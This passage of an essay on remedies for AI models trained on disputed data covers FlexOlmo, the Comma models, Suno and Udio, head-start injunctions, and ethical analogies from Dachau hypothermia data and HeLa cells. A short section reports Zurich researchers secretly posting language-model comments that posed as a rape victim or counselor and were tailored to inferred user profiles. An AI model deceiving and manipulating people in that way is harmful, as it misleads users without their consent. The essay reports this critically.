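### FlexOlmo: modules that come out

FlexOlmo, which researchers at the Allen Institute for AI built with several universities, applies the same idea to a language model with less waste. It is a *mixture of experts*, a model in which each layer contains several parallel blocks of weights, called experts, and a router that chooses which experts process each token.

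Shi and colleagues first trained the seven-billion-weight model described above on web text that they treated as free to use. They then copied that model's expert blocks for each of seven restricted collections, including news, computer code, Reddit posts and creative writing. They trained each copy on 50 billion tokens from its collection and kept the rest of the weights fixed. The combined model has 37 billion weights and uses about 20 billion of them for each token. To remove a collection, its owner or the developer deletes the expert trained on it and that expert's entry in the router. This removes the collection's influence on the answers, because no other expert trained on it.

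The guarantee does not strictly hold after an optional last step, in which the researchers adjust the router on public text that a classifier picked for its resemblance to the restricted collections. If a collection is later withdrawn, it has already influenced which text was picked. To meet the strict definition of exact unlearning, a developer would have to repeat this step after each removal or skip it. Skipping it lowered the average score over 31 tests only slightly, from 52.4 to 51.3, compared with 42.4 for the public model alone.

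Keeping the collections apart lowers performance somewhat. In a smaller comparison with four experts, on a small sample of questions, FlexOlmo scored 47.8. A similar model trained on all the data together scored 51.5, but used about twice the computing. The ordinary model scored 46.3 when it had the same computing as FlexOlmo and half the data. FlexOlmo also takes more computing to run. A three-expert version needed two and a half times as much per answer as a conventional model of the same base size.

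When the researchers removed the news expert, the model got worse at writing news and hardly changed on other tasks. They also tested memorization by giving models the first 32 tokens of 10,000 mathematical documents and checking whether any of ten continuations nearly matched the original. A conventional model that had trained on the documents reproduced 1.6 percent of them, FlexOlmo with its mathematics expert reproduced 0.7 percent, and the public model, which had not trained on them, reproduced 0.1 percent. Reproducing a text therefore doesn't prove that a model trained on it, because a few texts are so predictable that a model can complete them without having done so.

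FlexOlmo would suit a publisher that licenses its archive for three years and wants it removed afterwards. It does much less for a developer that mixed pirated books into the public model's training data. Every expert begins as a copy of that model, so the books affect all of them, and the developer has to retrain from scratch.

### Comma: a model without unlicensed text

Kandpal and colleagues tested how well a model performs when it is trained only on text that is in the public domain or under a license that lets anyone reuse it. They collected the Common Pile, eight terabytes of such text from 30 sources, including scientific papers, program code, government documents, Wikipedia, court decisions and old books. They trained two models with seven billion weights each, Comma v0.1-1T on one trillion tokens and Comma v0.1-2T on two trillion.

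The table compares them with Meta's Llama models of the same size, which were trained for the same amount but on unlicensed text. HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the sensible continuation of an everyday scene, PIQA consists of practical questions about physical objects, and HumanEval consists of short programming problems.

| Model | Training tokens | Average of 11 tests | HellaSwag | PIQA | HumanEval |
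|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 1 trillion | 53.4 | 76.2 | 77.2 | 19.9 |
| Comma v0.1-1T | 1 trillion | 54.7 | 62.6 | 70.8 | 36.5 |
| Llama 2 7B | 2 trillion | 55.8 | 76.2 | 76.7 | 26.1 |
| Comma v0.1-2T | 2 trillion | 57.4 | 64.4 | 72.5 | 44.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 trillion | 71.3 | 77.0 | 78.2 | 94.5 |

The Comma models do better on average and much better at programming, but worse on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense. Kandpal and colleagues suspect that the models' training data lacks relevant text. They cite research finding that HellaSwag scores depend heavily on personal blogs, tutorials, and writing about hobbies and sports, which people rarely release under open licenses.

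Their cleaner comparison used identical small models, each trained on 28 billion tokens from a different dataset. The model trained on the Common Pile scored 40.8 on average. The one trained on The Pile, an older dataset that included the pirated Books3 collection, scored 39.6, and the one trained on FineWeb, a carefully filtered collection of ordinary web pages, scored 43.7. So at this size, pirated books were not necessary for a decent model, and using unlicensed web text instead of the Common Pile raised the average score by about three points.

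Quantity is a bigger obstacle. After the researchers removed duplicates and poor text, 1.8 terabytes remained, or about 460 billion tokens by their conversion. Qwen3 8B trained on nearly 80 times as much. Comma v0.1-2T had to repeat some sources up to 16 times, and the team thinks this held it back. They warn against a direct comparison with Qwen3 because its budget was much larger, and the experiment doesn't show how a frontier model would perform if trained only on open text. The supply is growing, and about half of the collection dates from after 2019. But most of the digitized library books are from before 1929, so the collection has little modern fiction.

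Even this dataset may not be clean. People often repost copyrighted work under an open license they had no right to give. Kandpal and colleagues call this "license laundering". They dropped several sources because of it, but admit that some laundered text probably remains.

### Suno and Udio

Suno and Udio, which generate songs from written descriptions, promised to replace their models as part of legal settlements. Record companies had sued both in 2024 for training on recordings without permission. Warner Music Group settled with Suno in November 2025. Suno promised to launch licensed models and retire its existing ones (Constantin, 2026, *Suno launches AI music models trained on licensed Warner and BMG catalogue*).

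Suno launched the new models, called v6, on September 9, 2026, and said it would retire the earlier ones as v6 rolled out. ArtistDirect's *Suno Launches v6 AI Music Models with Licensed Catalogs* (2026) describes v6 as replacing every earlier model worldwide. Customers therefore lose access to the old models, but retiring a model doesn't necessarily destroy its weights.

Suno says it retrained the whole v6 family of models from scratch, and its chief executive, Mikey Shulman, confirmed that they contain no data from Universal Music Group or Sony Music. ArtistDirect's *Suno Launches v6 AI Music Models with Warner, BMG, and Believe Partnerships* (2026), which reports both statements, adds that Suno built a new dataset and that its partners control which tracks go into it. Constantin is less satisfied, because Suno did not disclose which catalogues it used, how much material they supplied or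 how the training worked.

Universal and Sony don't accept the account either. By September 18 they had filed a new lawsuit. Campbell (2026), in *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright*, reports that they allege, so far without a ruling, that Suno found a roundabout way to train v6 on unlicensed music. ArtistDirect describes v6 as combining licensed recordings with "user preference data", which could in principle provide such a route. This data usually records which of two generated songs a listener liked better. If the old models made those songs, their abilities helped shape the new models, even if the new dataset contained no disputed recordings.

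Udio has moved more slowly. It settled with Universal and Warner in late 2025 and agreed to build a licensed platform with Universal, but kept its existing service open with downloads blocked. In July 2026 its chief executive, Andrew Sanchez, still described a "rapidly growing catalog of AI-generated music", in Advanced Television's *Udio chooses BuyDRM to protect AI music platform* (2026). In September the Universal platform was still in development, according to ArtistDirect's *Universal Music Group Teams With ElevenLabs to Launch Fan-Focused AI Remix Platform* (2026). Udio's older models seem to have stayed in use long after the settlement that was supposed to lead to their replacement.

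### What the developer keeps

Even if v6 is as clean as Suno says, the company still has the subscription money and customers that the old models brought in. It probably also got better terms from Warner than a start-up without users could have. A court can take away the money through disgorgement if it can work out how much came from the wrongdoing, but it has no obvious way to take away the customers.

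Know-how also survives retraining. Shulman (2026), in *Introducing v6*, calls Suno's new models "the result of years spent advancing our technology", and the company spent most of those years on models that the record companies say it trained unlawfully. Its engineers learned which designs work and which settings make training fail. Even Comma benefited from this kind of knowledge, because Kandpal and colleagues took its design and many of its training settings from Meta's Llama models, whose developers had trained on pirated books. Nobody could sensibly order people to forget such lessons, and Meta had published most of them.

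Derivative models are the most concrete thing a developer can keep, and they depend on the original to different degrees. A version that the developer has only trained further, for example to follow instructions, starts from the original's weights and keeps almost everything in them. A new model trained on the original's answers (*distillation*) has none of those weights but can acquire much of the original's ability. The dependence is weaker still if the original only sorted or graded the new model's training data.

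*AI Model Disgorgement* presents training on another model's outputs as a possible remedy. In its "clean room", a model trained on the disputed works generates a synthetic dataset, a filter discards anything too close to an original, and a second model trains only on what is left. A classifier trained on synthetic images of flowers was right 52 percent of the time, compared with 96 percent for one trained on the originals, so the method was not yet practical in 2023. The researchers expected steady progress, and developers now routinely train language models on other models' text.

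A clean room may well protect an author against copying, since the second model never processes the author's sentences. But the developer still benefits from the disputed data, because the clean room is meant to pass on the useful part of what the first model learned. Kandpal and colleagues cautiously kept machine-written text out of the Common Pile, noting that it was unsettled whether anyone can put an open license on the output of a model trained on unlicensed work.

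A remedy has to cover models derived from the one trained on the disputed data, but an order covering every model the original influenced would include those for which it only corrected spelling in the training data. A workable order might cover further-trained versions and distilled models, and exclude models for which the original only filtered data. The developer would also need to record which models it used to train each new one.

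### Head-start injunctions

Retraining also leaves the developer with the time it gained by using the disputed data. Trade-secret law addresses this with what lawyers call a head-start injunction. The Uniform Trade Secrets Act, a model law that nearly every US state has adopted, lets a judge forbid the use of a stolen secret and continue the ban after the secret has become public, "for an additional reasonable period of time", to remove the commercial advantage gained from the theft.

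In *Winston Research v. Minnesota Mining* (1965), engineers had left a division of the company now called 3M, and their new firm built a competing precision tape recorder in about 14 months. 3M wanted a permanent ban, while the engineers opposed any ban. A federal appeals court upheld a two-year ban, roughly the time an honest competitor would have needed to develop such a machine once the secrets were public. In *Lamb-Weston v. McCain Foods* (1991), which concerned a secret design for a blade that cuts curly fries, an eight-month worldwide ban covered both the use of the blade and the sale of the fries.

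For an AI model, the court would have to estimate when the developer could have reached the same point lawfully. There are two lawful routes, and the lead is the length of the shorter:

lead = min(A, Δ / r)

A is the number of months needed to buy or license equivalent data and train on it. Δ is the number of points the tainted data added on an agreed test, and r is the number of points the developer was gaining each month by other means.

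About ten months passed between Suno's settlement with Warner and its launch of v6, which gives a rough idea of A. Suppose the tainted data added three points, roughly the gap between FineWeb and the Common Pile's text in the small-model experiment, and the developer was otherwise improving by half a point a month. The data then gave it a six-month lead, and the court would bar it from offering the model and its derivatives for that long.

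Each of these numbers is open to dispute. Experts could avoid the cost of a full-sized comparison model by estimating Δ with small ones, as Kandpal and colleagues did, but they would then have to argue about whether the result holds for a large one. The developer would say that r was high, and the record companies would say it was low. Ten months may understate A, because Suno negotiated as an established company with millions of songs to its name. A newcomer in 2023 might have waited years for a license or never gotten one.

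Delay also weakens the remedy. Lawsuits take years, while models are in use for months, so a ban on the original model may affect nobody by the time of judgment. OpenAI has said that no model it still offered in August 2025 had been trained on Library Genesis books. The authors' suits were still undecided at that time. The order would have an effect only if it covered models derived from the original or delayed the developer's next release. In a trade-secret case, a judge may refuse the ban and award money instead if honest rivals have already caught up.

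The legal basis is also less certain outside trade-secret law. The US Copyright Act allows injunctions to "prevent or restrain infringement", which fits a ban on copying better than a ban meant to cancel a developer's head start. A settlement could include the second kind of ban without that difficulty, but Warner's settlement with Suno did not, and Suno kept selling its old models until v6 was ready.

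A ban of this kind mainly helps competitors. In a trade-secret case the plaintiff usually is a competitor, whereas a novelist gains nothing when a chatbot disappears for six months and its users switch to another one. The record companies' position is closer to the tape-recorder maker's. Universal is developing its own platform with Udio, and its licensed product has to compete with any rival that keeps selling songs from a disputed model.

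## The Dachau hypothermia data and use with acknowledgment

Use with acknowledgment is a milder remedy than retraining or a ban. It requires people to state and condemn the origin of the knowledge they use. Doctors and ethicists developed it mainly through a long dispute over the hypothermia data from Dachau, the concentration camp near Munich where Nazi physicians froze prisoners in 1942 and 1943 and kept detailed records.

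### The experiments and their records

The German air force was losing pilots in the North Sea and wanted to know how long they could survive in the water and how to warm them after rescue. The physiologist Robert Pozos, in *Nazi Hypothermia Research*, describes a metal-lined wooden tank, two meters on each side, that held water and ice at 2.3 to 12 degrees Celsius. Doctors at Dachau put prisoners into it, some in flying gear and some naked. As the prisoners cooled, the doctors took their temperatures, listened to their hearts and analyzed their blood and urine. They then tried to revive the prisoners with hot baths, blankets, massage, heated sleeping bags, and the bodies of women they forced to lie beside them.

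The Dachau experimenters reported that people died at a core temperature of about 24 to 26°C, and that the cause was cardiac. Hot baths warmed people best, and another person's body heat did little. They also found that the core keeps cooling after rescue, which explained why some pilots had died after being brought on board.

Nobody knows how many prisoners died. Leo Alexander, a US Army doctor who investigated the experiments for the Nuremberg prosecutors, reported 107 experiments and at least 13 deaths. According to the trial record reproduced by the Mazal Library, the doctors used 280 to 300 prisoners, many of them two or three times, and 80 to 90 died.

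The SS physician Sigmund Rascher worked with two trained scientists, Holzlöhner and Finke, for the first months, then ran the experiments alone from October 1942. The SS killed him in April 1945. His patron Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, had kept the papers, and American soldiers found them in an Austrian salt mine, as the Los Angeles Times' *Can Evil Beget Good?* recounted in 1988. Alexander was appalled by what he read, but he judged that the final report met "all the criteria of objective and accurate observation" and urged American rescue services to adopt the hot bath at once.

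He was less sure about other parts because of a discrepancy described in Cohen's *The Ethics Of Using Medical Data From Nazi Experiments*. Rascher had told Himmler that the prisoners who died did so in 53 to 100 minutes, but his own laboratory notes gave 80 minutes to five or six hours.

### Citing the data without naming the source

The US government released Alexander's report in 1946 as *The Treatment of Shock from Prolonged Exposure to Cold, Especially in Water*, and scientists cited it like any other technical paper. The physiologist G. W. Molnar used it that year in an article on how long men survive in the ocean. In 1955 a team at a children's hospital in Washington used it in work on cooling patients during heart surgery. By 1984 at least 45 articles had used or cited data from Nazi experiments, most of them on hypothermia.

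Readers of those articles could easily have missed where the data came from. The ethicist Lynn Gillam writes in The Conversation that citations from the 1950s to the 1980s gave no hint of it. Caplan (2021), in *How Should We Regard Information Gathered in Nazi Experiments?*, worries that useful findings merge into general medical knowledge until nobody remembers that there was anything to acknowledge.

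John Hayward, a Canadian biologist who tested survival suits for fishing crews, was more open about it. He had chilled volunteers only slightly, so he used Rascher's cooling curve to estimate how long a suit would protect someone near death. In May 1984, NZPA-AP's *Scientists use data from Nazi human experiments* reported that he was uneasy about the data but convinced there would never be any other "in an ethical world".

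### The dispute, 1984 to 1990

The journalist Kristine Moe surveyed the practice that December in the *Hastings Center Report*, a bioethics journal. She wanted scientists to use the findings only if "the scientific validity is clear" (quoted in NOVA Online's *Holocaust on Trial*), no other source exists, and they acknowledge the horror that produced the findings.

Pozos brought the question to public attention in 1988. He ran a hypothermia laboratory at the University of Minnesota and never let a volunteer's temperature fall more than 2 degrees. About 1,000 Americans were dying of exposure each year, and Alexander's report covered the temperatures at which they died. Pozos planned to republish the data with his own evaluation, but Arnold Relman, editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, refused to print it, saying that nobody could trust work done in that way.

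Pozos had also asked the bioethicist Arthur Caplan, whose father was among the troops who liberated Dachau. Caplan argued in a newspaper column for using the data with a statement of where they came from and a moral judgment on the experiments, but without crediting the experimenters. Survivors, scientists, Nuremberg lawyers and soldiers wrote and called in response, and nearly all were certain about whether the data should be used.

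The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) faced the same question that spring. It was assessing phosgene, a poisonous gas that factories use to make plastics and pesticides, and its consultants had put Nazi data into a draft. According to Cohen, the data came from an experiment in which a German doctor exposed 52 French prisoners to the gas, killing four. Some EPA scientists doubted the records, which omitted the prisoners' sex and weight and how the doctor had measured fluid in their lungs. A consultant replied that weak and hungry prisoners could reasonably represent the most vulnerable people living near a factory. After 22 agency scientists wrote to the EPA's head, Lee Thomas, he banned the data within three days. Thomas also thought animal experiments and the records of accidentally exposed workers could supply similar information.

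In *Nazi Science* (1990), the surgeon Robert Berger, who had survived the Holocaust in Hungary, attacked the assumption that the Dachau data were worth arguing about. He reviewed the experiments and found critical shortcomings in their content and credibility. The Times of Israel's *Dr. Robert Berger, who discredited Nazi medical experiments, dies at 86* (2016) reports that he also found evidence of falsified data. A letter headed *Nazi science* (1991) objected sharply that Relman's journal, by publishing the article, had printed the very data it meant to ban. The journal had little choice, since a critic can't show that data are bad without discussing them.

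Pozos answered that Rascher had not worked alone, that Holzlöhner was the report's main author, and that standards for small samples and statistics were looser in 1942. He also pointed to later research that agreed with the Dachau results. In 1994, researchers warmed mildly chilled volunteers with another person's body heat and confirmed that the method works poorly, though they had dismissed the Dachau test of it as unusable because the prisoners were emaciated.

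Berger gives good reason not to rely on any particular number in the Dachau data, especially the times to death, though Pozos makes a good case that the main findings were right. But by Pozos's own account, most of those findings were already known from animals. A German group had shown in guinea pigs that fast rewarming works best, and a Russian scientist had reported the same in 1894. Researchers could have learned most of the rest by chilling air force volunteers by two or three degrees, with no risk of death.

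Survivors disagreed about whether the data should be used. A former Dachau prisoner, two of whose friends had gone through Rascher's procedures, wrote that there was no reason to withhold the results from further research. Susan Vigorito, who was three when she arrived at Auschwitz and whose twin sister died there after Josef Mengele's injections, found the word "data" sterile and said that she was the living data. Pozos reports anger among relatives, but also that a small number of Dachau survivors accept use of the data. These people happened to write or attend a conference, so their letters and speeches don't show what most survivors thought.

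### Complicity, endorsement and encouragement

A scientist who used Rascher's curve in 1984 did nothing to help Rascher in 1942. Complicity usually means contributing to a wrong, so the scientist could not have been complicit in that sense, and people who call such use complicit need another reason.

Most critics of using the data object that it endorses the experiments. Raymond Fink, in *Reject Nazi Data*, argued that a society which willfully uses such results tacitly approves of how the experimenters got them. Gillam and Caplan both reply that surgeons transplant the organs of murder victims, and nobody takes this as approval of murder. Cohen imagines a harder case, in which a doctor cuts the heart out of a dying patient and another patient will die without it. He concludes that surgeons should transplant the heart, but concedes that the data seem somewhat less certain to save a life than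 a healthy heart is.

The transplant example shows that using something need not mean approving of how it was obtained. Whether it does depends on what the user says and does. Papers that cited the Dachau data without saying where they came from were therefore at fault, because they treated a concentration camp like any other laboratory. Cohen still finds "more than a touch of moral hypocrisy" in condemning the experiments while using their results, because use gives the experiments some legitimacy even with a disapproving footnote. He nevertheless accepts the use of data that are sound, have no substitute and can save lives.

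Pozos defended the quality of the data but came to oppose their use on other grounds. He argues that using them treats the dead as physiological specimens and so repeats the Nazi idea that some lives are worth less. However, recording anyone's cooling curve treats that person as a specimen, and Pozos did this with his own volunteers. The difference is that they agreed to it. His argument therefore depends on consent, which acknowledgment cannot supply on behalf of the dead.

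If scientists cite results regardless of their origin, a future researcher may expect the same reward for similar abuse. Cohen doubts that refusing citation would have much effect on doctors who act under orders or for pay, and it could not deter Rascher, who was dead. The argument is stronger where the wrongdoers are alive and want what publication brings. Judges have long tested a similar argument in cases on illegally seized evidence.

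The argument from saved lives depends on how much better the tainted data are than the next best source. Hayward had a specific use for the Dachau data and a specific gap to fill, since nobody will chill volunteers to 25 degrees. The EPA later wrote a similar comparison into its rules for pesticide decisions. According to FindLaw's *Criteria and procedure for decisions to protect public health*, the agency may rely on unethical human research only if the data are crucial to a stricter limit that better protects public health. It must first consult an outside review board and the public, and must publish a thorough account of what was wrong with the research. The data must also be scientifically valid under a companion section, the eCFR's *Prohibitions applying to all research subject to this subpart* (2013). A manufacturer can never use such data to loosen a limit.

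### What Opinion 7.2.2 requires

The American Medical Association (AMA) set out its version of use with acknowledgment in Opinion 7.2.2 of its ethics code, quoted by Schweikart and Chaet (2021) in *AMA Code of Medical Ethics' Opinions*. Under the opinion, data from studies such as the Nazi experiments "should virtually never be published". The AMA allows rare exceptions when rigorous analysis has validated the data, they are "the only data of such nature available", and without them "human lives would certainly be lost".

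A physician who meets all of those conditions must then disclose that the studies fall short of current ethical standards, describe and acknowledge what was unethical about them, give compelling reasons for using them, and pay respect to the victims. The AMA therefore requires acknowledgment in addition to a strong case for using the data, and does not accept it as a substitute.

The requirements that the data be validated and that no other data exist are hard to meet together. Scientists normally validate a result by repeating the experiment, and an ethical repetition makes the original unnecessary, as happened with body heat in 1994. Nobody can ethically repeat the experiment at lethal temperatures, so it can't be fully validated. The nonfatal part of the Dachau curves matched American records of airmen rescued from cold water, and Hayward trusted the rest because its shape continued the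 trend at warmer temperatures. Both checks covered the part of the curve for which lawful data existed, so the part that only Rascher had measured went unchecked. A strict reading of the Opinion excludes the Dachau curve, since nobody has shown that particular people would certainly die without it.

Kirkwood (2021), in *When Research Serves Good Purposes*, thinks the AMA asks too little on behalf of victims. He would also ask who gathered the data, who gains from them, and how much they add to what is available elsewhere. He would treat the starvation records kept by Jewish physicians imprisoned in the Warsaw Ghetto more leniently than an oppressor's data. He would refuse any use that enriches the perpetrators' families and look for uses that benefit the victims' descendants or communities. The disputes over Henrietta Lacks's cells and the Havasupai blood samples were about sharing benefits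 in this way.

### An anatomy atlas and an experiment on Reddit

Nobody seriously doubts the accuracy of the anatomy atlas by Eduard Pernkopf, a committed Nazi who ran the anatomy institute in Vienna. His artists painted hundreds of plates from dissected bodies over two decades, and some signed their work with swastikas or SS runes. A University of Vienna investigation in the 1990s found that the institute had received at least 1,377 bodies of executed people during the Nazi years. The atlas later went out of print, but surgeons kept their copies because few other books show the small nerves in such detail.

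Schweikart and Chaet describe an operation for unbearable nerve pain in which the surgeon, Susan Mackinnon, consulted the atlas. The patient was afterwards "pain-free for the first time in years", but Mackinnon was troubled enough to seek advice. The question reached Joseph Polak, a rabbi and Holocaust survivor, who answered it in a 2017 text known as the Vienna Protocol, which deals mainly with what to do when someone discovers human remains from the Nazi era. Reasoning from the duty in Jewish law to save life, Polak concluded that most authorities would permit surgeons to use the drawings if they made known exactly what the drawings are. He saw the disclosure as restoring to the dead some of the dignity the Nazis had taken from them.

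Mackinnon's operation would fail the AMA's test if the test applied, because the patient's life was not at stake and other atlases exist. But the test covers publication, and Mackinnon only consulted an atlas. Polak's answer is better suited to cases like hers, where the knowledge is already published and a patient is in surgery.

In 2025 the question arose again, this time over living victims and researchers who wanted to publish. Members of the Reddit forum r/changemyview post an opinion and give credit to replies that change their minds. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted more than 1,700 comments there written by language models. Some of the accounts they used posed as a rape victim or a trauma counselor. For some comments, another model first inferred the original poster's age, sex and politics from earlier posts to tailor the reply.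 The researchers told the forum's moderators only after the experiment was over. Their draft reported that the AI comments changed minds three to six times as often as people's comments.

The moderators asked the university to prevent publication, arguing that it would encourage others to experiment on people without consent. The university's ethics commission formally warned the lead researcher but at first thought a publication ban would be out of proportion to the value of the findings. Reddit then threatened legal action, and the researchers decided not to publish.

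That was the right result even by a lenient standard. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had studied persuasion with posts copied from the same forum, without experimenting on its members, so the Zurich data were not the only data of their kind. Non-publication also denied the researchers the published paper they had broken the rules to get, a penalty that could not be imposed on Rascher, who was dead. The penalty was only partial, because the draft had circulated and anyone can still quote its main number.

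### Applying the rule to trained models

Copying a novel is nothing like killing a prisoner, and the comparison here concerns only the rule of use with acknowledgment. Pozos and Hayward had done nothing wrong, and the question was whether innocent people could use what a dead criminal left behind. An AI developer that pirated its training data, by contrast, is asking to benefit from its own piracy, which puts it in a position like that of the Zurich researchers. A hospital that adopts a diagnostic model, or a university laboratory that builds on Meta's published weights, is in a position like Pozos's, and use with acknowledgment is a sensible rule for them.

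Tainted training data is rarely the only data of its kind. Kandpal and colleagues' Comma models showed that openly licensed text is enough for a decent small model, though the open collection had little modern fiction. Lawful substitutes for recent novels are unavailable only in the sense that they aren't free. Unlike Rascher's prisoners, most living novelists can still consent or refuse, and a publisher can quote a price. Harder cases would be recordings of a language's last speakers made without their permission, or wrongly shared hospital scans of a disease so rare that no other large set exists. If only a model trained on such scans can detect the disease, the AMA's conditions come close to being met.

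Even then, only the benefit that the tainted data adds should count. A developer will point to everything its model does for patients, but most of that may come from lawful data. Training a clean model to measure the difference raises the same problem as validating the Dachau curve, because if the clean model does as well, the tainted one is unnecessary.

Acknowledgment would have to start with naming the source. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 listed Books1 and Books2 and described them only as collections of books from the internet. That is very close to citing *The Treatment of Shock from Prolonged Exposure to Cold*, because both labels are accurate but don't show readers where the material came from. A fuller practice already exists in the "datasheet" that Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed in 2018 for every dataset, which records who collected the data and how, and whether the people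 concerned knew and consented.

The EU's AI Act makes part of this compulsory. Since August 2025, any company that releases a new general-purpose model in the EU has had to publish a summary of its training content, and companies have until August 2027 to do so for older models. Under the European Commission's template, companies name the large public datasets they used and the internet domains from which they scraped the most content. They do not have to list individual works or admit that they had no right to a source. A pirated collection such as Books3 could therefore be listed simply as a public dataset. That would partly meet the first of the AMA's four duties, disclosure, but none of the others.

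Few developers will volunteer more, because an honest account can be used as evidence against them. Meta named Books3 among the training data in its paper on the first Llama model, and writers who sued the company in July 2023 quoted that passage in their complaint. In its Llama 2 paper, published the same month, Meta said only that the data came from publicly available sources. The two events are too close together to show that the lawsuit caused the omission, but a company's lawyers would be unlikely to advise candor after such a suit. A doctor who cited Alexander's report properly risked some embarrassment, but a developer that acknowledges piracy may owe damages, so an acknowledgment rule for models probably has to be compulsory to work.

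The value of disclosure to victims depends on what they can do with it. In September 2023 *The Atlantic* put a searchable index of Books3 online, and thousands of writers could find out for the first time whether their books were in it. A writer who finds a book there can sue, ask for payment, or demand that a developer leave it out of the next model. A summary of training data by domain name is much less useful to an individual writer. Neither kind of disclosure stops a model from reproducing a novel it has memorized.

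According to Gillam, society owes victims recognition of the wrong, a serious effort to punish the perpetrators, compensation for continuing suffering, and a duty not to forget or whitewash what happened. She thinks using the data might be acceptable only if society has broadly met these obligations, and then only with openness and condemnation. A developer that publishes a frank datasheet but keeps the model has recognized the wrong without meeting the other obligations.

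Publicly acknowledging the use of private data can do harm. Writers may want to see their names in an index of pirated books, but a datasheet that named patients whose records leaked into a training set would expose them a second time. The developer would have to tell each patient privately, which it can do only if it has kept the records and knows whose they are.

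## Henrietta Lacks's cells and the Havasupai blood samples

The prisoners who died at Dachau could not be asked what should happen to the records, but in two American disputes over human tissue, donors or their relatives were alive to answer. Henrietta Lacks's family gained a say over who may study the genome of her cells, and later won settlements from companies that had used them, but laboratories kept the cells. Members of the Havasupai, a tribe of about 650 people at the bottom of the Grand Canyon, got their blood samples back.

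### Why nobody recalled Lacks's cells

Lacks, a Black mother of five, went to Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore in 1951 for treatment of cervical cancer. According to her estate's account, as set out by the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland in *Lacks v. Ultragenyx Pharmaceutical, Inc* (2024), a surgeon cut two pieces of tissue from her cervix while she was under anesthesia, without telling her and for no medical reason, and gave them to George Gey, the hospital's head of tissue research. Researchers had long tried and failed to keep human cells growing outside the body, but hers kept dividing. She died that October. Gey told people that the cells, known as HeLa, came from a "Helen Lane", and *Lessons from HeLa Cells* reports that the original researchers gave them to anyone who asked.

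By 2013 some 74,000 publications had cited HeLa cells, according to *A New Chapter for the Lacks Family* (Hudson, 2013), a presentation by the deputy director of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). A recall would have had to reach every laboratory in the world with a culture, because the cells could be regrown from a single missed vial. It would also have interrupted research on cancer and vaccines. The family did not ask for a recall in 2013, and NIH (2013) described the relatives as wanting the research to continue. There was also no obvious legal ground for one, since no federal rules restricted research on patients' cells in 1951.

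### The 2013 agreement

In March 2013 German researchers published the genome of a HeLa line online. Lacks's relatives objected, and the researchers took the data down, which is easier to do with a file than with a cell culture. Zimmer (2013) reported that the family worried most about what the sequence would reveal about Lacks's children and grandchildren.

A second genome paper was already pending at *Nature*, so NIH's director, Francis Collins, and Hudson met the family three times over four months. Under the resulting agreement, scientists must apply to NIH for the full genome data. They may use it only for biomedical research, may not contact the family, and must disclose any commercial plans and report every year. The agreement does not provide for paying the family. According to *NIH Approves First Uses of HeLa Genome* (Callaway, 2013), two relatives sit on the six-member group that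 reviews the applications, and the group approved the first uses that September.

The agreement covers very little of what laboratories do with the cells. Hudson pointed out that public databases already held 1.3 trillion letters of HeLa sequence and that anyone with the cells could sequence them again. NIH expects the researchers it funds to deposit new genome data in the controlled database, but it can only encourage others to do so.

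NIH also suggested wording for publications in which researchers thank Lacks and her family and state that scientists established the cell line "without her knowledge or consent". This is close to use with acknowledgment, though it does not condemn what the doctors did.

### *Moore v. Regents*

John Moore, a leukemia patient, asked the courts whether a person still owns cells that doctors have removed. According to his complaint, his doctor at the University of California, Los Angeles, David Golde, recommended removing his spleen in 1976 without mentioning that he planned to use part of it for research. For the next seven years Moore travelled from Seattle to give blood, skin, bone marrow and sperm, because Golde told him his health required it. Golde also assured him the samples had no commercial value. Meanwhile, the university patented a cell line grown from Moore's white blood cells.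 Golde acquired rights to 75,000 shares in a biotechnology company, and he and the university were to receive at least $440,000 from that company and a drugmaker.

In *Moore v. Regents of University of California* (1990), the Supreme Court of California assumed that Moore's allegations were true and considered whether they gave him a case. It rejected his claim for conversion, which means interference with someone else's property. Moore had not expected to keep his cells after surgery, and state law left patients little control over removed tissue. The patented cell line was "factually and legally distinct" from the cells in his body, because growing it had taken inventive work.

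The judges also worried that other scientists who received the cells could be liable, because conversion does not require the defendant to have known of the wrong. Researchers would have had to investigate the "consensual pedigree" of every sample, at a time when laboratories routinely copied cell lines and passed them on free of charge.

The court did allow Moore to sue over consent. A doctor must tell a patient about any research or financial interest that might affect the doctor's judgment, and Moore could claim that Golde had not. Golde alone owed this duty, as the treating physician, so the university and the companies could be liable only through him.

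An AI developer can use part of this reasoning, since model weights, like a patented cell line, take much skilled work to produce. But the court mainly wanted to protect innocent recipients, a group that does not include a developer that pirated the books itself.

### The estate's suits against companies

Lacks's estate has avoided the ownership question by suing for *unjust enrichment*. In Maryland, the plaintiff must show that the defendant received a benefit from the plaintiff, knew of the benefit, and kept it when it was unfair not to pay. The estate sued the laboratory supplier Thermo Fisher in October 2021. The company argued that the claim came too late and that it had bought the cells in good faith (University of Maryland, *Family of Henrietta Lacks celebrates settlement*). It settled in 2023.

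The drugmaker Novartis settled in February 2026. Insurance Journal's *Viatris Settles Lawsuit Over Use of Maryland Woman's Cells in Drug Research* (2026) reports that Viatris, another drugmaker, settled that March. All three settlements are confidential, so the public doesn't know what the companies paid for decades of using the cells. The estate's law firm, Seeger Weiss, lists the case against Ultragenyx, which grows material for gene therapies in HeLa cells, as still active.

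That case has produced the most detailed ruling so far. In May 2024 Judge Deborah Boardman refused to dismiss it, and in March 2025 she rejected a second attempt to end it. She did not decide whether Lacks owned the tissue after its removal, because the claim did not depend on ownership. She relied on the *Restatement of Restitution and Unjust Enrichment*, a summary of US law that judges often follow. In one of its examples, a doctor secretly sells a patient's blood to researchers for $25,000. The patient cannot sue for conversion but can recover the $25,000.

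In another of its examples, which is closer to wrongfully acquired data, a local pharmacy sells its customers' records to a national chain, violating their privacy. The customers can recover what the pharmacy earned by selling the records, or what the chain earned by using them.

Ultragenyx also argued that its profits were too remote from an operation in 1951. Boardman answered that remoteness can reduce the sum a defendant owes but does not defeat the claim. The *Restatement* illustrates this with a landowner who runs tours of a cave, knowing that 30 percent of the cave lies under a neighbor's land. The landowner owes the neighbor 30 percent of the profits from the tours but none of the profits from the hotel built nearby for visitors.

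The ruling is a limited precedent. It decided only that the estate may try to prove its case. Maryland gives plaintiffs three years to sue, and Ultragenyx could not use that limit as a defense at this stage, partly because it had never registered to do business in the state. Federal copyright law also generally displaces state claims of this kind over copied books, so the approach suits medical records or private photographs better than novels.

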